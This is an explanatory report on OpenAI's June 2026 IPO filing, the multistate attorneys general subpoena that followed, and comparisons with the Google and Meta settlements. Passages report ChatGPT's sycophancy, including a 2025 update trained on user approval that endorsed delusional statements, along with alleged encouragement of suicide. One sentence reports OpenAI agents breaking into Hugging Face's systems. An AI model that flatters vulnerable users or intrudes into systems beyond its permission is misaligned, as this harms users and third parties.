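# OpenAI's June 2026 IPO Filing and the State Attorneys General Investigation

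## What did OpenAI file, and what did the states demand, in June 2026?

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in late 2022 started the boom in artificial intelligence. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had taken a first formal step towards selling shares to the public. On 12 June New York's attorney general, acting with other states, served it with a legal demand for documents about its business and its effects on users.

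A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected in most states, who can investigate companies and sue them under state law. When a company's products reach people across the country, several attorneys general often run a joint inquiry, called a multistate investigation, in which their offices share documents and usually negotiate as a group. They tend to begin with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. A subpoena is not a lawsuit, and a company that receives one may never face charges. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* rightly described the subpoena sent to OpenAI as information-gathering.

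An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. To hold one in the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The statement includes a prospectus, which tells investors about the company's finances, risks and legal proceedings. A company may first send the SEC a confidential draft. SEC staff review it before the public can see it, and the company can then revise it, wait, or drop the plan. OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially, so only the company, its advisers and the SEC know what it contains.

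### The filing

In a two-paragraph notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had "recently submitted" the draft. It explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI had not decided when to list. "It may be a while", it wrote, because some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company, but the submission gave it the option of listing sooner. OpenAI issued the notice under Rule 135, an SEC rule that lets a company briefly announce a planned offering without making a legal offer to sell shares. It gave no price, number of shares or target date.

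OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had announced its own confidential submission on 1 June (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). Anthropic gave about as much detail as OpenAI. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* quoted a statement that Anthropic's timing would "depend on market conditions and other factors".

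OpenAI was already one of the most valuable private companies in the world. In late March 2026, it had raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. According to The Paypers, the company expected its spending on computing power for AI research alone to reach roughly the amount it had just raised by 2028, and it expected to burn through $85 billion that year even if sales doubled from the year before. Those projections help explain why OpenAI would want the option of a stock market listing even after raising so much. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told the Associated Press, in remarks that Fortune (2026) carried, that she wanted the company "to be ready" and that public markets were much bigger than private ones. She also saw a listing as a "credentializing moment" because outsiders would then be checking the company's balance sheet.

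OpenAI said it had not decided when to list, though some coverage made the timing sound clearer. An anonymous source told Reuters that a listing was possible by September, at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion, and both details were widely reported. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026.

### Counting the days

From the announcement on Monday 8 June to the subpoena on Friday 12 June is four days. Several journalists made it five. Tom's Hardware did so in an article that itself dates the subpoena to 12 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) counted five days from the filing to the moment the investigation became public, which would be right for Saturday 13 June, the day the article appeared. But The Wall Street Journal had broken the story on the Friday, within hours of the subpoena. (The Next Web put the Journal's report on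 the Thursday, which would make the gap three days.)

A second problem with the count is harder to fix because OpenAI has not made public the date it submitted the draft. The company said only that it had done so recently, though many outlets treated 8 June as the filing date. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), for instance, reported that the company filed "today". The SEC must have had the draft by 8 June, but could have received it days or weeks earlier. The interval between submission and subpoena is therefore at least four days, and anyone who reads one event as a response to the other is doing so without a start date that only OpenAI and the SEC know.

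SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI business behind the chatbot Grok, began trading on the stock market on Friday 12 June. Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June over the safety of ChatGPT, the first state to do so. On Thursday 11 June, a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself.

### What the states asked for

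The subpoena is not public. Outsiders know its contents from The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters saw it, and from the person who described it to Reuters. The Journal's account, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Investigated By Coalition of America's State Attorneys General* reproduces at length, has New York demanding documents under these headings:

- advertising
- user engagement and retention
- consumer data and health data
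- activities involving minors and seniors
- deep learning models
- the sycophancy of those models
- company policies

Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) gives the same list, except for sycophancy. Neither account includes the detailed requests that would fall under each heading, so readers have to infer some of what investigators hope to learn.

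Advertising could mean OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT or the advertising it accepts. On the first, attorneys general who enforce consumer protection law (state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices) would want to compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what its staff knew. On the second, OpenAI said in its statement after the subpoena that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids". Records of the advertising it accepts could show who sees the advertisements and whether anything people type into ChatGPT helps to select them.

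Engagement and retention measure how often and how long people use a product, and whether they come back. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reported that the investigators are looking at whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use. Usage figures alone would not prove much, since people also return to a product because it is useful. Records of design decisions would be better evidence, for example if they showed that OpenAI had tested two versions of a feature and kept the one that held people longer, over the objections of its own safety staff. No such document has come to light from this investigation.

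Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It affects engagement because people often like to hear that they are right, and a developer that tunes a model on users' approval can end up rewarding flattery. The result is usually just a bad answer, but agreement can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or delusional, and critics have accused ChatGPT of offering encouraging words to such people. Documents under this heading could show when OpenAI measured sycophancy, how strong it was in each version, and whether the company knew about it when it released a model.

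On health data, Tom's Hardware pointed out that people reveal more in conversation than in a search box. In ordinary use, they tell a chatbot about symptoms, distress, money and family trouble. The states could find out how much of this OpenAI keeps and for how long, who inside or outside the company can see it, whether OpenAI uses it to train new models, and whether these practices match its privacy policy.

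An earlier letter helps explain why the states paired minors with seniors. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies to demand better chatbot safeguards. The deaths they cited, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), included those of a 14-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 76-year-old, and a murder-suicide involving a 56-year-old man and his 83-year-old mother. The Connecticut office did not say which company's product each of them had used. For minors, the relevant records would cover how ChatGPT estimates a user's age, how often the estimate is wrong, and what changes when it classifies a user as a child. It is less obvious what records OpenAI would have for older users, and the states might also be interested if it had no safeguards specific to that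 group.

The last two headings, deep learning models and company policies, are the broadest. Deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT, in which developers train very large networks of simple computing units on huge quantities of data. A demand for documents about deep learning models could cover almost anything technical, including test results, known failures and the reasons for changes between versions. The Next Web understood company policies to include internal rules on safety testing before a release, a detail that is in neither the Journal's list nor Reuters'. Internal rules are useful to investigators mainly for comparison with what employees did and what the company said in public.

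### Who is asking

OpenAI has confirmed the subpoena and some of its topics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg on the Friday that the company was cooperating. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* summarised a New York Times story in which OpenAI said on the Saturday that it had received the subpoena the day before and that the request covered user data, the safety of minors and advertising, among other practices. The evidence for the other topics comes from the Journal, which saw the document, and from Reuters' source.

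Reuters noted on the Friday that no one had publicly announced the investigation. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general on the Saturday but had received no reply by the time it published. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) therefore referred only to "several states." OpenAI declined to say which states were involved.

Reports conflict on which states lead the group. New York's role is not in doubt, because it sent the subpoena. The New York Times listed New York and Colorado among the leaders, while ConsumerAffairs named New York and California without giving a source. The Times's version is better supported because it seems to come from people with knowledge of the inquiry. Tech Digest, whose article closely tracks the Times's, attributes the names of New York and Colorado to sources who asked for anonymity because the investigation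 was ongoing. California may still be a member of the group.

Headlines around the world said 42 states were investigating OpenAI, a figure that probably began as a mistake. The opening of the Journal's story, which *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quoted the next morning, refers to "a coalition of state attorneys general" and gives no total. The number 42 appears further down in the longer extracts on Slashdot, as the number of attorneys general who signed the December 2025 letter.

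The earliest known report to link the number 42 to the subpoena is a story by the Turkish agency Anadolu. Bernama carried it as *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026) on the morning of 13 June in Malaysia, when it was still Friday night in New York. Anadolu credited the Journal for the whole account. Later in the story, it wrote that "the 42 state attorneys general" had sent a letter to OpenAI and its competitors, as if the same group had sent both the letter and the subpoena. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware soon put the number in their headlines. By Monday, Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) stated as fact that the subpoena was served on behalf of a 42-state coalition.

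No list of the investigation's members has appeared. The only list of 42 is in the Connecticut release, and it covers the letter's signatories: 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands). New York and Colorado both signed. California did not, so if ConsumerAffairs is right that California is part of the investigation, the two groups cannot be identical. The investigation could still include many states. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the letter represented "nearly every attorney general from across the country", and offices that had signed a joint warning would be likely to join a joint inquiry. Until a state publishes a list, the safe description is New York, very probably Colorado, and an unknown number of others.

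### OpenAI's response

In a short, conciliatory statement, OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively with their offices". It did not dispute the states' right to make the request, nor did it complain that the request was too broad.

OpenAI told the Associated Press more, nearly all of it about children and people in distress. It said ChatGPT now had "a more protective experience" for both groups, with safeguards that steer them towards real-world help and people they trust. It said it had also built a system to predict users' ages and released tools for parents. Tech Digest quoted another line, addressed to bereaved families: "None of this changes what families have gone through". The company then promised to learn and improve.

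All of these assurances concern the current version of ChatGPT, but a subpoena for internal records also covers earlier versions. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not say when it had introduced the safeguards or how they work.

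## Did the filing prompt the subpoena, or the subpoena delay the offering?

The filing probably didn't prompt the subpoena, and the subpoena probably didn't delay the offering. The attorneys general had been warning OpenAI since August 2025 about much of the conduct the subpoena covers, and those who have explained the delay have cited price, markets and AI safety. But no attorney general has publicly explained why New York served the subpoena when it did, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's deliberations comes from anonymous sources.

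### Three explanations for the timing

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's filing prompted the subpoena. If so, there should be little sign that the states were preparing before the company's plans became known. The states would probably be asking about matters relevant to a share sale, and they would have sent similar demands to other AI companies preparing to go public.

Alternatively, the states may have been working towards a subpoena anyway and happened to finish that week. If so, one would expect earlier warnings on the same subjects, from many of the same offices, that grew firmer over time.

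Both events may also have grown out of ChatGPT's success. By June 2026 ChatGPT had around 900 million users, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. A product that size generates complaints to attorneys general, and running it takes more money than private investors may want to supply. Legal trouble and fundraising would then build up together over a year or two, and the states would turn to the largest chatbot maker early on. This would also give the states a reason to have been preparing an investigation regardless of the filing. It can explain why both events fell in the same year, but not why they fell in the same week.

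### What the states had already done

On 25 August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General, the offices' shared professional body, wrote to the heads of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, on behalf of 44 attorneys general. The immediate cause was Meta, which had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to internal documents cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). The signatories wanted every company to adopt rules against sexualising children. They warned that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly causing harm, but proposed no specific enforcement action.

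The attorneys general (2025) were much tougher in their letter of 9 December 2025 to thirteen companies, which extended their complaint from children to users of every age. They objected to sycophantic outputs and to "delusional" ones, meaning false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's claims to be a living person. They named four kinds of state law that might apply: duties to warn users of risks, rules against marketing defective products, bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and protections for children's privacy online. "We are concerned that you are violating those laws", they wrote. They added that some chatbot conversations might be criminal in some states, for instance if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit a crime or gave mental health advice without a licence.

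They then set out sixteen changes and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Some were routine, such as safety tests before release and staff training. Others would have cost a chatbot company money or control:

- a warning about harmful outputs, permanently visible on the screen where people type
- recall of a product if the company could not stop dangerous outputs
- a separation between decisions about revenue and decisions about model safety
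- outside audits that state and federal regulators could review
- direct notice to users whom the chatbot had exposed to potentially harmful outputs

All thirteen companies received the same text, but parts of it concerned OpenAI in particular. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's own May 2025 post to support their point that training a chatbot on users' approval can make it more sycophantic. For the Connecticut murder-suicide, they cited a television station's report on ChatGPT's suspected role.

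Much of the subpoena follows from this letter. Five of the seven headings that The Wall Street Journal reported match topics in it: sycophancy, minors and seniors, the models, company policies, and engagement and retention. (The attorneys general had described manipulating users to increase retention as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's ability to choose.) The letter does not cover the other two, advertising and health data, so the states must have widened their interest between December and June. OpenAI's growth into new lines of business could account for that. The offering is a less plausible explanation, since none of the seven headings concerns shares, investors or the company's finances, though the detailed requests might.

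The lists of signatories are of limited help in tracing the investigation's origin. Comparing the names in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* with those on the August letter gives 34 offices that signed both, including New York and Colorado. California signed only the August letter. But every state except Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin signed at least one of the two, so almost any group of states that investigated OpenAI would overlap heavily with these lists. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the December effort, and Pennsylvania and New Jersey were to hold the follow-up meetings with the companies. New York led neither letter but sent the subpoena, so the investigation may have begun as a separate New York project that drew on the same concerns, rather than as the December group's planned next step.

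New York was active on AI in the meantime. A week after the January deadline, its attorney general was one of 35 who wrote to xAI, the developer of Grok, about sexual images the chatbot had made of people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images*. In a December announcement, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong had said he expected attorneys general "to remain active and engaged on this in the coming year". Florida, which had signed both letters, sued OpenAI on 1 June, a week before the company announced its filing.

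The subpoena arrived 21 weeks after the January deadline. The attorneys general's offices could plausibly have spent that time reading the companies' replies, finding them inadequate and agreeing on which documents to demand. The interval is also long enough for something else to have influenced the date.

### When the offering became public knowledge

The states could have learned before 8 June that OpenAI was heading for the stock market. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) reported at the end of October, two months after the August letter and about six weeks before the December one, that the company might file in the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion. On 20 May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a draft prospectus and might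 file within days (summarised in Shetti (2026), *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO in coming days or weeks*). A source told Reuters the same day that the company hoped to list as early as September.

If the 8 June announcement triggered the subpoena four days later, several attorneys general's offices had to agree on an investigation, settle its scope and draft a wide-ranging subpoena within a single working week, which seems very unlikely. But an office that already had a draft could have read the May reports and decided to serve it before a September listing. It would have had 23 days to do so. The expected offering could therefore have affected the date even though the states' interest in OpenAI was much older.

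Anthropic offers a rough comparison for judging whether the filing prompted the subpoena. It had received both letters and had announced its own confidential submission on 1 June, so states that were reacting to filings had as much reason to pursue it. Condon, reporting for the Associated Press on 13 June, mentioned Anthropic's planned offering and a federal order, in the news since the day before, that required the company to cut off foreign users from two of its models. He mentioned no state subpoena to Anthropic. The comparison is weak because subpoenas are often secret, and because ChatGPT's larger audience would be reason enough to start with OpenAI.

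None of the attorneys general issued a press release, which also suggests that they were not trying to exploit the publicity around OpenAI's share sale. Most attorneys general are elected, and one who wanted that publicity would normally have issued one. However, someone showed the subpoena to the Journal on the day New York served it, and that person could have been on either side.

Coincidence is more plausible here than it first seems, because there was so much news about the offering. Reports that OpenAI was about to file came out on 20 May, OpenAI made its announcement on 8 June, and reports of a delay followed in late June. A subpoena served on any day in between would have fallen within ten days of one of these, and journalists could have written a similar headline.

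On the available evidence, the filing did not start the states' inquiry into chatbot harms. The prospect of a listing may have hastened the subpoena, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### How a listing could help the states anyway

An investigation can put pressure on a company that wants to go public, even if nobody intended it to. Before buying shares, investors want to know how much the company might have to pay and whether it might have to change its product. Early in an investigation, nobody can answer either question with much confidence, so some investors will offer less and others may stay away. The company can remove the doubt by settling, and it may accept stricter terms to do so before the sale. The states have no such deadline and can keep reviewing documents.

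OpenAI did face this pressure in June 2026, but it was limited. The company had raised $122 billion in March and had not committed to a listing date, so it could also wait. The states had less to gain from the listing once it began to recede, but they did not lose interest. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, a group of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This was a different group acting on a different matter, so their demand is not evidence of anyone's motives in June, but it does show that states were willing to press OpenAI when no share sale was close.

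### Why the offering slipped

The opposite theory is that the subpoena delayed the listing. OpenAI did at one point plan to list sooner, in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. But people inside and outside the company already doubted that timetable before 12 June.

In late May, Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* estimated that OpenAI could realistically list in mid-to-late 2027, partly because investors would want to see how it handled $1.15 trillion in infrastructure spending commitments. In its 8 June announcement, OpenAI warned that a listing "may be a while". The same day, Altman told staff on Slack that he expected one "within the next year", but that "many things could cause it to be sooner or later in that range", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026), citing The Information. One of those things was progress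 on AI that can improve itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* quoted him as saying that there might be "good reasons to be a private company during that time". Altman was therefore already allowing for a listing as late as June 2027 four days before the subpoena.

In late June, The New York Times published the first detailed account of a delay. Three people involved in the discussions told the paper that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Quartz's (2026) summary, the company's advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He called anything below $1 trillion a nonstarter. That was over a third more than the $730 billion at which private investors had valued the company in March, excluding the money they were investing.

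The advisers warned that small investors might not show much enthusiasm for OpenAI's offering. SpaceX had raised more than $85 billion in its own offering, but by 25 June its shares had fallen about 24 per cent, from a peak of $202 to $153. Technology stocks were volatile, and OpenAI had made a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* summarised the Times's explanation as worries about the stock market and growing losses.

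None of these summaries mentions the attorneys general. A company has little to gain from announcing that a legal investigation has upset its plans, so silence in an official statement from OpenAI would mean very little. The silence of the Times's sources is better, though still inconclusive, evidence that the subpoena did not delay the offering. They described a chief executive holding out for a price that his own advisers thought the market might not pay, and people willing to reveal something that unflattering had no obvious reason to protect the company by leaving out a subpoena.

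SpaceX began trading on the day New York served the subpoena, so the dates cannot establish which event prompted any change in OpenAI's thinking over the next two weeks. However, The Week's *OpenAI* quoted Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times, who wrote in mid-June that OpenAI's decision rested more on how SpaceX's offering went "than on just about anything else". The advisers' concerns two weeks later fit his account.

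Delaying the offering also had a financial cost. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, lost more than 12 per cent of its market value in a day after the Times's report. It had borrowed $40 billion to fund that commitment and had to repay the loan by March 2027.

### From "within the next year" to "not 2026"

On 19 August Friar, the finance chief, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business continued to do well, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, relays a fuller account that CNBC obtained from two people who knew what she had said. Friar described a listing as one more way of raising money and said that the money raised in March gave the company plenty of flexibility.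 She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, with $11.5 billion in the second quarter against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. If OpenAI expects investors to compare it with this faster-growing rival, it has a commercial reason to wait for better figures.

Altman said of the offering's timing, "I would say not 2026", in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, published on 12 September. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation. His explanation had changed since June. He now argued that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI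 delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that he was happy to do that work "as a private company".

The context suggests that "safety" did not include the states' investigation, although the word is broad enough to cover it and the subpoena does concern harm to users. Days earlier, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and calls to slow its development had followed. In the same interview, Altman talked about the risk of losing control of the future to AI. These fears are about much more powerful systems, not about whether ChatGPT flatters a distressed teenager or how it handles health data.

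Altman's explanation also warrants some scepticism. Safety is a more attractive reason for waiting than a disagreement over price, and by September the company had been leaning towards 2027 for more than two months. But he had told staff in June that advances in AI might make it better to stay private, so he did not invent the argument for Fortune. Price and safety may both have mattered, and safety may have become a more pressing reason, or a more convenient one, over the summer.

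No one with knowledge of the decision to delay the offering has publicly cited the investigation as a reason. The investigation may have been one more reason to wait, as an open legal problem would be at most companies, but the delay is easy to explain without it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the most recent statement of its plans at a Wall Street Journal conference in California on 4 November. He said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). This was weaker than Friar's statement to staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company that year, because a company can be ready to list and still decide to wait.

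## What can 42 attorneys general do to OpenAI, and what could it cost?

The attorneys general can make OpenAI hand over documents, and they can ask courts to fine it and order changes to how ChatGPT works. OpenAI would have to pay only if a judge or jury found that it broke the law, or if it agreed to pay. Judging by what Google and Meta paid, a settlement with most states might cost OpenAI between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion, probably spread over years. Having to change ChatGPT could cost it more.

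The reported total of 42 attorneys general is unconfirmed, and it matters less than the headlines suggested because each one enforces a separate state's law and can leave the group at any time. Ten states have already sued OpenAI on their own, and it is not publicly known which of them, if any, belong to the coalition.

### How a multistate investigation runs

A few offices with the staff and the interest usually take the lead. In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, The Innovation Attorney explains that one office usually coordinates, and a single subpoena produces evidence for all the members. Small states benefit from an investigation they could not afford alone, and the company can deal with one group of lawyers instead of dozens.

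The company then negotiates over the subpoena. Its lawyers typically ask to turn over records from a shorter period, search fewer employees' emails and have more time to respond, and they hand over documents in batches over many months. If the two sides can't agree, OpenAI could ask a New York court to narrow the subpoena or throw it out, and the attorney general could ask the court to enforce it. Investigators may also question employees under oath. All this can happen before anyone files a lawsuit. That gives the attorneys general an advantage over private plaintiffs, who normally have to sue before they can see internal documents.

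The deadlines for suing keep running during the investigation. New York has six years to bring its main type of claim, so it has until late 2028 to sue over conduct from ChatGPT's first weeks in late 2022. The limit is four years under California's main consumer statute and three under Colorado's. States and companies therefore often sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadlines for an agreed period. This lets states preserve their older claims without rushing out a complaint. It also spares the company a public lawsuit for a while, which matters a good deal if it is preparing to sell shares. Neither OpenAI nor any state has disclosed such an agreement.

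The attorneys general may drop the matter, sometimes without telling the public. They may settle, usually through a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order so that a judge can punish the company for breaking it. Or they may sue, together or separately. No state has to accept terms the others negotiate.

The coalition has announced no further step since June. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) described the coalition's inquiry as still open in mid-October. Six months without news is normal at this stage. The states that investigated Meta's Instagram filed a complaint almost two years after opening their inquiry.

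### What New York and Colorado would have to prove

New York's broadest power is section 63(12) of its Executive Law, which lets the attorney general sue anyone who engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single misleading statement to many users could qualify. Fraud includes deception, concealment and false promises, and the attorney general does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Illegality includes breaches of other laws, so the attorney general can also use the section to enforce those laws. A court can order the company to stop the conduct, compensate people and give up profits.

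New York's General Business Law bans deceptive business practices (section 349) and false advertising (section 350). The usual test is whether a statement or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, and a court can add up to $10,000 when the victim is 65 or older, which gives New York one practical reason to ask about seniors.

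Since February 2026, section 349 has also covered unfair and abusive practices in cases that the attorney general brings. A practice is unfair, roughly, if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This could help the state challenge features that keep people talking to a chatbot, which may not involve any false statement. But courts would probably judge older conduct under the older wording, and much of what the states have complained about happened in 2025 or earlier.

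Colorado has to prove more than New York does, but it can collect more. Under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices in Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, the attorney general must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older. Internal documents matter more in Colorado because they are the best evidence of what a company knew.

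The Innovation Attorney points out that state consumer protection laws do not generally require an attorney general to prove that any particular consumer was hurt. This is the biggest difference between the states' position and that of the bereaved families who have sued OpenAI and must connect a death to what ChatGPT wrote. A state can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time.

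An episode from April 2025 shows how such a case might work. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements, withdrew it four days later, and attributed the behavior to training the model on users' approval. According to The Innovation Attorney, the states may treat this as an unfair practice if OpenAI knew that training for approval could conflict with accuracy and tested the update too little before release. But OpenAI also withdrew the update quickly and published an explanation, as a careful company should, so the case would depend on what its staff knew before the release.

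### How OpenAI might defend itself

Newsroom America expects OpenAI to borrow three of Meta's arguments: that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened the app, and that the company has since added strong safeguards.

The First Amendment argument may be stronger for OpenAI than it was for Meta. Much of the dispute over social media was about how companies rank other people's posts, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that personalised feeds for minors are not protected speech. A chatbot produces words, so an order about what it may write is closer to regulating speech. The argument is much weaker against legal claims about OpenAI's marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

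Users' earlier troubles would matter most if a state claims damages for particular injuries, and less in a deception case, where the state need not prove an injury. The new safeguards may persuade a judge that further orders are unnecessary, but they do not cancel penalties for earlier conduct, and a jury may wonder why they came so late.

OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The defence is weak for ChatGPT because OpenAI's own system writes the answers. The Next Web reported in June that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots, but The Innovation Attorney considers the question open, at least where a user asks for help planning a crime. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not block the state's claims against Meta over design, even though Meta does publish other people's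 posts.

OpenAI could also argue that its broadest promises, such as benefiting humanity, are too vague for anyone to rely on, and that it tells users ChatGPT makes mistakes. The states would have to find more specific statements.

### Google's location records

The Associated Press reported in August 2018 that Google kept storing people's movements after they turned off a setting called Location History. A separate setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and also recorded location. A group of states led by Oregon and Nebraska investigated whether this had deceived users. On 14 November 2022, forty attorneys general announced that Google would pay them $391.5 million, which they called the largest privacy settlement ever reached by a group of states. Google also agreed to explain its location settings more clearly and to make the key information hard to miss.

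The investigation took about four years and cost Google very little. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $283 billion in 2022, so the payment equaled roughly twelve hours of revenue. Google mainly had to change what it told people, and it could keep collecting location data from anyone who left the settings on.

States outside the group settled separately. Arizona, which had sued in 2020, settled for $85 million in October 2022, and California for $93 million the following year. Texas settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, more than three times what the forty states had shared, though that sum covered two other privacy complaints as well as its location claims.

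### Meta and young users

The case against Meta is a closer match for OpenAI's, because it concerned children, design and safety claims. It also went much further. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, recounts it from one state's perspective. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook, as Meta was then called, to abandon a planned Instagram for children under 13. A national investigation of Instagram began that November. In October 2023, a group of states sued in federal court in California, while others sued in their own courts.

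Twenty-nine states sued Meta in the federal case, according to The Malta Independent's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), and nine attorneys general filed separately, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. They accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

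Two other cases reached juries first. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered a further $567 million to repair the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. Only the Los Angeles verdict was for negligence and involved Google, though The Next Web described both verdicts that way and added the two jury awards together. The New Mexico penalties came under a consumer protection statute, so that case is the better guide to what an attorney general might win from OpenAI.

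The multistate trial against Meta opened on 18 August 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The judge signed a consent judgment eight days later. Meta and the states had negotiated for more than two years but agreed only after the trial began.

Public accounts put Meta's settlement at $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates a guaranteed $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion from the payment schedules. Most of the money is due in instalments over ten years. About $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting comparable limits, and the total includes $459 million for unrelated complaints about Facebook users' data. The Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Largest Big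 Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the Meta settlement. New Mexico had already won at trial, and Florida's attorney general said the terms were not tough enough (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*). If New Mexico's $942 million survives any appeal, the state will have won more than three times Minnesota's maximum of $307 million, with little more than a third of Minnesota's population. Together with Texas's deal with Google, this suggests that a state with a strong case can do better alone, though it risks losing and pays for its own trial.

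If the OpenAI inquiry moved at the same speed as the Instagram one, the states would sue in about May 2028 and settle in early 2031. They might well move faster, since attorneys general now have experience with this kind of case and some have already filed complaints against OpenAI.

### The states that have already sued OpenAI

*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI entities and Altman. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. The claim against Altman rests on allegations about his personal role, including that he chose which features went into production. Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim, probably to keep the case in state court.

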